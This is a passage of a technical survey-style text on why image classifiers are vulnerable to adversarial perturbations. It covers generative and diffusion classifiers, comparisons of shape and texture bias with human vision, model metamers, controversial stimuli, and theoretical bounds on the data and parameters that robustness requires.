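H holds the second derivatives of the log-likelihood, each Σ holds the variances and covariances of the pixel values in one collection, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Where the log-likelihood curves downwards, as it does around a peak, the collection with less variance scores higher. House numbers have nearly the same average as CIFAR-10 but less variance in all three colours, so the researchers say that house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The approximation is crude, and the researchers worked it out in full only for a restricted form of Glow. But it predicts that fading a picture towards grey will raise its likelihood, and they found that it does.

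A high likelihood is poor evidence that a picture belongs with the training data, even in the simplest model. If a picture's 3,072 values are independent and normally distributed, the most probable picture is the average one, and its log-likelihood is 1,536 nats above that of a typical sample. Yet sampling would practically never produce it, because there are so many more of the less probable pictures further from the average.

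Nalisnick and colleagues mention two proposed corrections. One is to add foreign pictures to the model's training data. The other is to train several models and combine their likelihoods into a score, the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, that falls where the models disagree. Both corrections improved the detection of foreign pictures that nobody had designed to evade it. An adversarial image is harder to detect because it differs from a real photograph by a few grey levels and its maker can design it to fool the detector as well as the classifier.

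### Recognising digits by redrawing them

Handwritten digits gave the idea its clearest success. Schott and colleagues call their method analysis by synthesis. They trained ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. Each contains a generator G_y that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of its digit. To classify a picture x, the program finds the z with which each generator comes closest to redrawing it. Apart from constants, the score of class y is

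max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]

The double bars stand for L2 distance, σ is a fixed noise level, and the penalty discourages unusual values of z. An autoencoder normally has a second network that estimates z directly from the picture, but an attacker could mislead that network like any other. The program instead tries 8,000 random values of z for each digit and improves the best one over 50 gradient steps.

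The method is robust because a small change to the picture changes the distances only slightly. Suppose the closest 3 the generators can draw is 2 away from the picture, and the closest 8 is 5 away. After a perturbation of length ε, the 3 is at most 2 + ε away and the 8 is at least 5 − ε away, so the answer cannot change until ε reaches 1.5. With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average guaranteed distance of 0.69, provided the search finds the best z.

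They then attacked the model in three ways: with an L2 budget of 1.5, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, and by changing up to 12 pixels by any amount. In the "rounded" versions, the program first sets every pixel to black or white.

| Model | Unaltered | L2 | L∞ | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, rounded | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
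| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

No model does well in every column. The adversarially trained network resisted only the L∞ changes it was trained on. Analysis by synthesis without rounding withstood the other two kinds but did badly against L∞ attacks, which can move the picture much further than the L2 limit allows. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves it an L2 distance of 8.4. Rounding raised the model's L∞ figure to 77%, but much of the gain came from the rounding itself, which took an ordinary network from 0% to 64%.

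The appearance of the successful attacks is perhaps better evidence for the method. Perturbations that fooled the ordinary network were almost invisible, while many of those that fooled analysis by synthesis produced digits that people would also find ambiguous. Schott and colleagues also started from noise and searched for images that each model would classify with at least 90% confidence. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks gave unrecognisable patterns that much confidence, but analysis by synthesis did not. This is partly because they added a constant to each class's score, which evens out the probabilities when every class fits badly. The same change did not help ordinary networks.

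The search for z makes it hard to compute gradients through the model, which could make the model look more robust than it is. Schott and colleagues acknowledge this, and they included attacks that need no gradients and one designed against their model. The measured figures are still upper bounds on its robustness, since a stronger attack might lower them.

On CIFAR-10, a preliminary version classified only 54% of unaltered pictures correctly. One reason may be that it judges a match by pixel distance. In an example from Theis and colleagues, a barely visible shift of two pixels made a different picture the nearest neighbour of a CIFAR-10 picture. A generator of photographs also has to reproduce detailed backgrounds, such as the leaves behind a bird, while a generator of digits only has to reproduce a few strokes on black.

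### From digits to photographs

Fetaya and colleagues used the same kind of Glow classifier for digits and photographs, so they could compare the two directly. Their program rejected any picture whose likelihood was below a threshold. The attacker could change a digit by an L2 distance of at most 1.5 and a CIFAR-10 photograph by at most 0.13, about a quarter of the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

A gradient attack aimed at both the label and the threshold for rejecting improbable pictures changed the label of at least 99% of the pictures, but only 14% to 17% of the digits and 3% to 6% of the CIFAR-10 pictures passed the threshold. If this had been the only attack tested, rejecting improbable pictures would have seemed to work.

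The researchers also used the boundary attack, which needs only the program's answers. It starts from a real picture of the wrong class and moves it step by step towards the picture under attack, keeping the wrong label and staying above the threshold. This attack failed on every digit and succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture.

The difference comes from the likelihood of the intermediate pictures. A blend of two digits had a much lower likelihood than a real digit, so the threshold blocked the route from one digit to the other. A blend of two CIFAR-10 pictures had a higher likelihood than either original. That fits the result with faded pictures, since blending two unrelated photographs also reduces the contrast.

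Giving a picture the wrong label does not make its likelihood unusually low. For a model to be 99.999% sure of one class among ten, that class's log-likelihood needs to be only about 14 nats higher than each of the others. Log-likelihoods run into the thousands and differ by much more than 14 nats from one picture to the next. A picture of a bird can therefore have a normal likelihood under the cat class, even when the model is certain that it is a bird.

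Fetaya and colleagues constructed an example in which even a nearly perfect model fails. Nearly all points of class A lie in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1 + Δ, and nearly all points of class B lie in a distant shell between radius 2 and 3. A tiny share of each class lies inside radius 1, where A is much more common than B. The model describes B exactly but spreads A evenly over the ball of radius 1 + Δ. This error barely affects the model's likelihood, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. With 3,072 dimensions and a Δ of 0.1, only about one part in 10¹²⁷ of the ball's volume lies within radius 1.

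The model therefore underestimates how often A occurs near the centre and assigns that region to B. An attacker can take almost any point of class A, move it inwards by at most Δ, and make the model classify it as B with high confidence. The move raises the likelihood, so no likelihood threshold would catch the attack. This example shows that modelling the pixels does not guarantee protection in general. The attacks on CIFAR-10 are better evidence of how often models of real photographs fail in this way.

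### Diffusion models as classifiers

Image generators have improved greatly since those experiments. Many are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, a program mixes a picture x with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the picture remains. The network receives x_t and the label y and has to predict ε. A diffusion classifier adds noise to a new picture, predicts the noise once for each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest average error:

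average over t and ε of ‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction. With the correct label, the network should be better at separating the noise from the picture. The error stands in for −log p(x | y), which a diffusion model cannot compute directly.

The average needs many samples for every class. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) tested such a classifier on 100 ImageNet classes, using 25 samples for each class and another 250 for each of the best five. That takes 3,750 runs of the network per picture and about 100,000 times as much computation as ResNet-50. The classifier's accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 91.9% for ResNet-50.

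*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) describes CIFAR-10 classifiers that had a better model of the pixels but were still vulnerable to adversarial images. They were built from close relatives of diffusion models and had the highest accuracy of any generative classifier at the time. Their likelihood was also competitive, so they largely avoided the trade-off between accuracy and likelihood that Fetaya and colleagues had found.

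More recent diffusion classifiers may be stronger. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) list adversarial robustness among the advantages of these classifiers. They add that randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture, can mathematically guarantee some of this robustness. But the computation required makes a full evaluation on ImageNet impractical. RobustBench doesn't accept these classifiers because it excludes defences that rely on randomness or an optimisation loop while classifying, which adapted attacks have often defeated. Results for diffusion classifiers are therefore hard to compare with those of the adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard.

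Randomness can make a classifier look robust when it isn't, because a perturbation computed from the gradient for one draw of noise may fail on the next. An attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many draws. When Huang and colleagues attacked a classifier built on the internal features of a diffusion model in this way, its robust accuracy dropped substantially. They then fixed the noise to remove the randomness and trained a linear classifier on such features. This classifier withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it was not competitive with adversarially trained ones.

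Those features are still useful as an aid to adversarial training. Huang and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls a classifier's internal features towards those of a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, this raised the robust accuracy of their best network from 71.31% to 72.03%, and on ImageNet it raised that of another network from 54.34% to 56.42%. (All four networks also trained on synthetic pictures from diffusion models.)

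As a control, the researchers replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that had learned to label noisy pictures. In a smaller CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy was 64.09% with the diffusion model's features and 62.62% with the control's. The control's result was lower than the result with no such term. So learning to model the pictures improves robust accuracy in a way that learning to label noisy ones does not, but only by a point or two.

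### Cleaning a picture before classifying it

Another defence uses a generative model to try to remove the perturbation before an ordinary classifier labels the picture. Early versions replaced the picture with the nearest one that a generator could produce, or with a similar picture of higher likelihood. A later version, called purification, uses a diffusion model. It adds enough noise to drown out the perturbation, and the model then removes all the noise.

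Schott and colleagues explain why the early versions failed against attacks designed to beat them. Many adversarial images look like normal data, so the generator may have nothing to remove. The classifier at the end is also as fragile as before. An attacker only needs a perturbation that makes the generator output an image the classifier gets wrong, and with enough natural variety in the images, such a perturbation will almost always exist.

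Purification with diffusion models has similar problems. Huang and colleagues report that its reliance on randomness has left it open to attacks designed for it, and that it adds a lot of computation for every picture. A purifier can stop a perturbation made against the classifier alone, which helps when the attacker does not know about the purifier. But robust accuracy is measured against an attacker who knows the whole system.

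### Shortcuts, sketches and human errors

The strongest results for generative classifiers concern unaltered pictures that differ from the training data, such as photographs from a different hospital or drawings in place of photographs. Unlike attacks, these natural shifts involve no search for the worst case, so a classifier can handle one problem and fail at the other.

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) studied shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In a collection of portraits labelled "blond" or "not blond", very few of the blond people are men, so a classifier can do well by using gender as a clue. On the group of pictures where such clues mislead most, an ordinary classifier reached 50.5% accuracy and a diffusion classifier 69.4%. On slides of tissue from a hospital that was not in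 the training data, the figures were 78.3% and 90.8%. The diffusion classifier did better on all four image collections. The best alternative method came close on the portraits, with 68.9%, but not on the others.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to a difference in training loss. Once a shortcut gives the right answer on most pictures, the classification loss is nearly zero, so the network learns little else. A model of the whole picture can always improve its likelihood, so it keeps learning. They confirmed this pattern in text classification, where the discriminative model's gradients faded on most examples but the generative model's did not.

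But the advantage depends on the data. Li and colleagues tested classifiers on an artificial problem with one reliable feature and one shortcut. A simple generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after only 16 examples, while a discriminative one needed thousands. When they made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one, whether or not the shortcut helped. The generative classifier gives more weight to features that vary little within a class. In the original problem that was the reliable feature, but a faint pixel pattern can be just as consistent, so a generative classifier could also come to rely on non-robust features.

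Chen and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends to other generative models. Their classifier is autoregressive, meaning it converts a picture into a series of coded pieces, called tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it.

| Classifier | ImageNet photographs | Sketches | Objects in unusual settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 45.5% | 34.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 94.2% | 52.0% | 36.3% |
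| Diffusion classifier | 90.3% | 53.7% | 29.4% |
| Autoregressive classifier | 89.3% | 34.0% | 24.5% |

The diffusion classifier did well on sketches but not on everyday objects in unusual settings, and the autoregressive one did poorly on both. Chen and colleagues infer that the robustness to sketches probably comes from training to remove noise rather than from modelling images as such. They also found that random noise too faint to see changed 69% of the tokens. Although this noise was not designed as an attack, it made the likelihood unstable enough to reduce accuracy. Averaging over several noisy copies recovered much of the lost accuracy.

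Diffusion classifiers also resemble people in some respects. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos in which these classifiers, like people, had a shape bias, meaning they tended to go by an object's outline when its outline and surface texture suggested different classes. They also tended to misclassify the same pictures as people did. Li and colleagues caution that the models in this line of work had trained on a great deal of extra data, which might explain the resemblance. Their training on noisy pictures might also explain it. A control experiment by Jaini and colleagues partly supports this second explanation. Huang and colleagues report that, in the control, training an ordinary classifier on similarly noisy pictures also increased its shape bias, but made it less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

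## Whether classifiers have concepts of objects

A model can predict every pixel of a panda photograph well without representing a panda as an animal with a body, a head and four legs. Saying that a classifier has no concept of a panda, or that it "lacks semantic understanding", only restates its error if the sole evidence is that a little noise changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". Many people draw this conclusion when they see an adversarial image.

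The claim that classifiers are fooled because they lack concepts can be tested if it predicts something other than the errors it is meant to explain. A person who has the concept of a cat can recognise one by its whole shape, even in a black silhouette. They ignore irrelevant differences, such as lighting, and largely agree with other people about which animals are cats and which are dogs. Researchers have compared networks with people on all of these abilities. If the claim is right, networks that do better in these comparisons should also be harder to fool.

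### One calculation for explanations and attacks

A bank that uses a program to refuse a loan can explain the decision with a counterfactual, which is the smallest change to the application that would have led to a different decision. For example, an applicant who earns £30,000 might have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Finding such a change means solving

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

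Here x is the loan application, x′ the changed version, d the distance between them, f the program and y′ the other decision. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that the same calculation produces adversarial images. It explains a loan decision in terms anyone can follow, but the change it finds in a photograph is noise that explains nothing.

Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations, gave two reasons why these differ from attacks on images. They argued that attacks usually change many pixels a little, whereas a good explanation changes only a few variables, and that altered photographs are not possible real images. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. An attacker can often change a network's answer by altering a single pixel, and this doesn't explain the answer any better. Altered images can also still mislead a network after somebody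 has printed and photographed them, so they can occur in the world. Browne and Swift think explanations differ from attacks because they use variables that mean something to the applicant, such as income, rather than the redness of one pixel.

They use "semantics" to mean the relation between a sign and what it stands for. A unit inside a network means "whiskers" to the extent that its activity reliably goes with whiskers, and this can be measured. The evidence they review is mixed. One unit responded to golf balls, tennis balls and footballs, which is close to a human category, but another responded to cats, foxes and cars, which people don't usually group together.

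This argument explains why people can't make sense of a perturbation, but not why such a small one fools the classifier. A loan program that uses only meaningful variables can still reverse its decision over a single pound if the applicant is right at the limit. Adversarial images are surprising because even clear photographs are that close to the point where the classifier's decision changes. Using meaningful variables would not by itself move that point further away.

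### Whole shapes and surface textures

Early tests of whether networks recognise shapes seemed to contradict each other. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found that networks trained only on photographs become sensitive to small variations in shape and can account for many human judgements of shape. But *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* reports that the same group's networks classified only about 40% of silhouettes correctly.

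Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, took silhouettes that networks classified correctly and scrambled them, so that short stretches of the outline kept their curvature but the overall shape was lost. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks did nearly as well as before. The researchers then gave the original silhouettes jagged edges instead, keeping the overall shape. People had no difficulty with these, but the networks classified very few of them correctly.

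The two findings are compatible because a network can be sensitive to shape by detecting short pieces of curved edge, without registering how the pieces fit together. People do register how they fit together, which Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) call configural processing in *When Models See Wholes*. Baker and Elder (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, using animal silhouettes whose parts they had rearranged.

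Networks also give a lot of weight to surface texture. They classified a teapot with the surface of a golf ball by its surface, for instance. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues turned this kind of conflict into a standard test. A program repaints a picture of one object with the texture of another, and the shape bias is

answers that match the shape / (answers that match the shape + answers that match the texture)

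A shape bias below 50% means that the network classifies by texture more often than by shape. The measure ignores answers that match neither. A network that names the shape in 6 pictures out of 100, the texture in 4 and something else in 90 therefore has a shape bias of 60%, although it hardly recognises shapes.

Kato, He and colleagues tested shape recognition more directly in more than 200 networks of many designs. According to the Swiss news site cash.ch, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or filled the whole picture with many small objects, which preserved the detail but destroyed the outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of recognition across all versions, and the networks consistently did worse than people on silhouettes. Networks trained on pictures with accompanying text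 came closer to people overall, but lost that advantage when the task depended on overall shape.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the animal or object easily. Most of the networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies "crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" or "nematode". This result is more striking than the one with silhouettes, but it is weaker evidence that the networks can't recognise shapes. The picture does contain a grid of crosses, and a classifier that can give only one answer can't name both the crosses and the cat. An empty silhouette contains nothing else to name, so a network that gets it wrong has failed to recognise the shape.

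The difference has also persisted in other recent experiments. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on highly fragmented pictures of everyday objects such as bananas and shovels. Nearly all the networks failed as soon as the outlines were broken up. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) describes tests with 120,000 pictures of objects with substituted textures, seen from many angles. Networks again relied on texture more than people did.

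But networks differ in this respect. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests them with pictures whose pieces form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another. Networks that did better on this test were also more robust to noise, although random noise is a much easier test than an attack.

Texture bias probably has little to do with adversarial images. Fur still looks like fur, and a golf ball still has visible dimples, after every pixel value has changed by a few grey levels. A classifier that relied on texture as people see it should therefore withstand an adversarial perturbation about as well as one that relied on outlines. The non-robust features that such perturbations can reverse are mostly too faint for people to see as texture. A network that picks up fine local detail may well be both biased towards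 texture and vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, but correcting one weakness may not correct the other.

### Pictures that are the same to a network

To recognise a cat in any position and any light, a network has to respond in the same way to many different pictures. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether the differences that a network disregards are also ones that people disregard. They recorded the outputs A of one stage of a network for a photograph. Then they started from random noise and changed its pixels by gradient descent until the outputs A′ for the new picture were nearly the same, by minimising

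‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

A model metamer is an image that produces the same outputs as a photograph at one stage of a classifier. The later stages receive only those outputs, so they process the metamer as they would the photograph and give it the same label.

People saw each metamer briefly and chose one of 16 categories. Metamers from the first stages of a network looked much like the original photographs. People recognised fewer metamers from later stages, and they did little better than guessing on those from the last stages of all ten networks in the main experiments. Many of these metamers looked like noise, yet the networks classified them as reliably as they classified photographs. Networks that had learned without labels gave similar results, so training on labels is not the cause. Networks that recognise spoken words also had metamers that people could not understand.

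A robustness test checks whether a network gives the same label to pictures that look the same to people. The metamer test reverses this, checking whether people give the same label to pictures that produce the same response in the network. A network can pass one test and fail the other. A program that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly robust, because no attack can change its answer, but people would not agree that all the pictures show cats. Feather and colleagues describe the opposite case, a model that passes on every pixel unchanged. Its metamers are copies of the original photograph, so people recognise them, but a classifier placed after it could be as easy to fool as any other.

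In real networks, robustness is only loosely related to whether people can recognise the metamers. Adversarial training made metamers considerably easier to recognise, though never as easy as photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and the share of late metamers that people recognised was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Something about adversarial training other than robustness itself therefore seems to make the metamers easier to recognise.

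Feather and colleagues also tested networks trained on repainted photographs to make them rely more on shape and less on texture. People found these networks' metamers as hard to recognise as those of ordinary networks.

A search that starts from noise may end with a noisy picture even when the network would accept a clearer one. To reduce this problem, the researchers added a penalty to the search that favours smooth pictures. People then recognised more of the ordinary network's metamers, but still fewer than they recognised of an adversarially trained network's metamers made without the penalty. The search may also not find typical metamers, which matters more for comparing networks than for showing that unrecognisable metamers exist.

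Other networks could not recognise most of the late metamers either. The share they recognised closely followed the share that people recognised, with a correlation of at least 0.86 for both pictures and sounds. Much of what a network disregards is therefore peculiar to that network. If networks shared a set of categories that differed from ours, they should recognise one another's metamers. People may have peculiarities too, but nobody can compute a metamer for an individual brain to check. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes in training and design reduced networks' peculiarities, so a recognition system can at least have fewer of them.

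Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied large changes that leave a network's answer the same. An ordinary attack keeps the change below a limit and looks for a different label. Borji's attack keeps the change above a limit and preserves the label:

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y

Each step changes the picture x′ to lower the loss for the correct label y, then moves it back out if it is too close to the original x. A ResNet-18 still gave CIFAR-10 pictures their correct labels, with nearly 100% confidence, at an L2 distance of 16 from the originals. That is 32 times the usual limit, or a change of about 74 grey levels in every value if spread evenly.

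Borji has less evidence that people fail to recognise these pictures. Only five people took part in a pilot, so the main results come from a second network used as a stand-in for human viewers. Its accuracy fell to about 49% on the altered pictures, but random noise of the same size reduced it to about 15%. Changes this large therefore tend to hide an object even without an attack, and the attack is unusual because it keeps one network's answer the same. As with metamers, this effect tends to be specific to that network. When Borji made such pictures from ImageNet photographs with one network, another gave the original label to only 10% of them.

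Adversarial training did not reduce the success of this attack. This need not contradict the results with metamers, because the attack counts as successful whenever the picture has changed enough and the label has not, whether or not people can still recognise the object. With an adversarially trained network, some of the change might even make the object clearer.

### Where the boundaries lie

A network and a person can agree on every clear photograph and still disagree about the boundaries between categories. Controversial stimuli, which are images that two models confidently classify differently, test this directly because at least one of the models must disagree with people. Golan and colleagues had earlier used them with digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. When an adversarially trained network disagreed with an ordinary one, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. When two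 adversarially trained networks disagreed, people often couldn't recognise the images, so they provided little evidence about category boundaries.

Reznik and colleagues solved this problem by searching only among pictures from BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. For each picture x they chose two classifiers, f and g, and a different target class for each. If the targets were "lion" and "race car", they minimised

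−log f(lion | x) − log g(race car | x)

The sum is close to zero only when both classifiers are almost certain of their different answers. An evolutionary search adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator, trying 22 candidates in each round for up to 500 rounds. The search used only the classifiers' probabilities, so a classifier gained no advantage from having gradients that are hard to compute.

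The researchers used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, which make six pairs, and eight classes, such as "indigo bird" and "garbage truck". They selected three images for every combination of a pair of classifiers and an ordered pair of classes, 1,008 in all. Each of 60 participants judged 168 images with no time limit, so ten people judged each image. Participants chose between the two target classes and indicated whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

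The table gives each classifier's agreement with people on the images made to target it. The last column also accounts for how confident the classifier and the participants were. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people | Score including confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% | 0.10 |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% | 0.02 |
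| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% | 0.15 |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% | 0.07 |

None of the figures for agreement between classifiers and people differed significantly from the 50% expected by chance. When confidence was taken into account, the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, did slightly better than chance. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. Even on images that all ten people classified the same way, the classifiers agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When participants were certain of their answers, the classifiers agreed with them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, and other people did so at least 92.6% of the time.

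The design accounts for part of this result. The two classifiers behind an image always give opposite answers, so a participant who disagrees with one agrees with the other, and the four percentages have to average about 50%. But each percentage could still have been far from 50%. To check this, Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who followed one of the classifiers but disagreed with each other as much as the real participants did. That classifier agreed with the simulated participants 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. If any of the four classifiers drew its boundaries where people do, its agreement with the real participants should have been similarly high.

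However, the figures near 50% are a poor measure of how far the classifiers are from people, because four classifiers that were all fairly close to people would have the same average. Images that target other classifiers are more informative. On these, the four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 adversarially trained networks, which had no part in making the images, agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, with an average of 67.3%. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they do not share a set of boundaries of their own either.

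This comparison still favours people somewhat. All the images came from disagreements between adversarially trained networks, and some of the 17 are similar in design to the networks under attack. Nobody searched for images on which two people would confidently disagree.

Among the 17 networks, the more robust ones did not agree with people more often. The study measured six correlations between agreement with people and a network's size, accuracy or robustness. They ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant. With so few networks, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but a strong one is unlikely.

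This may be because adversarial training only covers images close to the training photographs. The budget of 4/255 allows an L2 distance of at most about 6 from a training photograph, a small fraction of the usual distance between two photographs. Training therefore requires the right answer near each photograph, but does not directly constrain the boundaries in the large spaces between photographs, where people still judge images consistently.

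The researchers tested only networks designed to withstand L∞ attacks, and only one trained copy of each, so they cannot separate the effect of a network's design from chance variation in training. Participants also had to choose one of two labels. Someone who saw neither a lion nor a race car could report guessing but could not reject both. The study therefore measures where people put the boundary between two given classes, which is only part of what they know about either.

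### Teaching the categories people use

We can test more directly whether missing concepts cause the problem by giving a network more of the structure of human categories and seeing whether it becomes more robust. ImageNet's labels are mostly very specific, including 120 breeds of dog, whereas people also use broader categories such as "mammal" and "vehicle". In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) varied the labels used in training. They trained small networks on 30 everyday classes, such as "banana" and "van", on the ten broader groups these belong to, or on one set and then the other, in either order.

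The network that learned the broad groups first and the everyday classes second performed best on altered pictures overall, particularly those with noise or blur. It also had the highest shape bias, 59% when it had to name the everyday class. Ahn and colleagues then tested how well the networks predicted which of three pictures people would judge the odd one out. When two of the pictures came from the same broad group, networks that had learned the broad groups predicted people's choices about 90% of the time, and the network that had learned only the everyday classes did so 87% of the time. The best possible result was 92%.

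A control experiment casts doubt on whether human categories were responsible for the greater stability. Ahn and colleagues also trained a network on meaningless groups, one of which contained flutes, lemons and lions, before it learned the everyday classes. It sometimes did as well as the network that had started with real groups. The benefit may therefore come from learning coarse distinctions first, whether or not people would recognise them. Even the best network still lost about half its accuracy under changes that hardly matter to people.

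Ahn and colleagues did not attack their networks, so their experiment does not show whether broader labels raise robust accuracy. Better results with noise and blur are a poor guide to accuracy under attack. Training on human similarity judgements, which Ahn and colleagues used only as a test, would probably not help much against attacks. People usually compare photographs of different objects, and these photographs differ by far more than a few grey levels, so the judgements would do little to determine how a network responds to such a small change.

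A network can therefore withstand every small change to a photograph and still have strange category boundaries further away, while another with a good sense of shape, or of which objects belong together, can still have a boundary very close to ordinary photographs. Adversarial training makes networks more robust and, in some ways, more like people, but the most robust adversarially trained networks are not clearly the most human-like. Many classifiers do lack something that deserves to be called a concept of an object, but nobody has yet made a classifier robust by giving it one.

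## How much visual data people and machines learn from

A CIFAR-10 classifier learns what a cat is from 5,000 small photographs, while a child spends years watching cats walk, sleep and climb. If becoming robust takes more examples than becoming accurate, classifiers may be fragile because their training sets are too small. But a child's experience also differs in kind from a set of labelled photographs, and that difference could matter even if the child had seen fewer images than the network.

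### Why robustness can take more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a CIFAR-10 network that adversarial training had made almost perfectly robust on its training pictures. Much of that robustness did not carry over to new pictures, on which its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. For handwritten digits, the gap in robustness between training pictures and new ones was small.

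To find out whether a larger collection is really necessary, the researchers analysed an artificial problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each picture has d values:

x = y · θ + σ · g

Here θ is the average picture of the first class, g is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Suppose every value of θ is either +1 or −1, and the learner has to find out which. The noise is strong (σ is a fixed fraction of d^(1/4)), so a single value gives almost no information about the class.

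A learner with one labelled example can use w = y · x as its weights and classify a new picture by the sign of w · x. These weights equal θ plus noise. The θ part adds about d to the score, always with the correct sign. The noise adds d random terms that mostly cancel, leaving about σ²√d, which is a fraction of d, so one example is enough for high accuracy on unaltered pictures.

As with any linear classifier, an attack of size ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Absolute values don't cancel, so the noise in the weights adds up and strengthens the attack. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight from σ to σ/√n. Reducing it to the size of the signal in a typical weight therefore takes about σ² examples, which is of order √d.

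With 3,072 values and σ = 3.7, for example, a classifier built from one example labels about 99.99% of unaltered pictures correctly. If an attacker can shift every value by 0.5, its accuracy falls to about 2%. A classifier that averages 14 examples is almost always right under the same attack. A person needs to label only the first example, because the classifier built from it can label the other 13 almost without error. This is the reasoning behind using unlabelled photographs to make classifiers more robust.

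Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no cleverer method can avoid the extra examples. Apart from a constant, any learner needs at least

ε²√d / log d

of them. For the proof, they let θ itself be random. After seeing n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is some pattern z, whose values are all close to zero when n is small. The attacker subtracts z from every picture of the first class and adds it to every picture of the second. As far as anyone can tell from the examples, both classes are now centred on the same point, so a classifier can only guess. The same two perturbations work against every classifier trained on those examples, which means that this simple problem also produces transfer.

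The proof assumes a learner who knows nothing about θ in advance. A second problem in the same paper shows that some knowledge of how the pictures arise can remove the need for more data. In this problem, every value in an unaltered picture is exactly +1 or −1, so a program can undo any perturbation smaller than 1 by rounding each value to +1 or −1, and one example is enough again. Building a similar step into a network reduced the number of examples it needed to become robust on MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs.

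The predicted gap also appears with real photographs. On a collection of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered pictures stopped improving with far fewer training pictures than robust accuracy did. But we cannot use the artificial problem to calculate how many photographs of cats would be enough, because nobody knows which σ or θ would describe them.

### Why robustness can take a larger network

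A network also needs enough adjustable weights, or parameters, to fit its examples without abrupt changes between them. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure abruptness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. If a score has a Lipschitz constant of 2, a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.5 can change it by at most 1. For a network with p parameters that fits n training examples of d values each, they proved that

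Lip(f) ≥ c · √(nd / p)

apart from logarithmic factors. The number c depends on how closely the network fits the training labels. The law applies only if the fit is closer than the noise in the labels justifies, so that the network has memorised some accidents.

The proof starts with a single function f whose Lipschitz constant is L. In a high-dimensional space, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, another effect of concentration of measure. The chance that f matches n random labels is therefore tiny, at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to match the labels, p has to be at least about nd/L², which restates the law.

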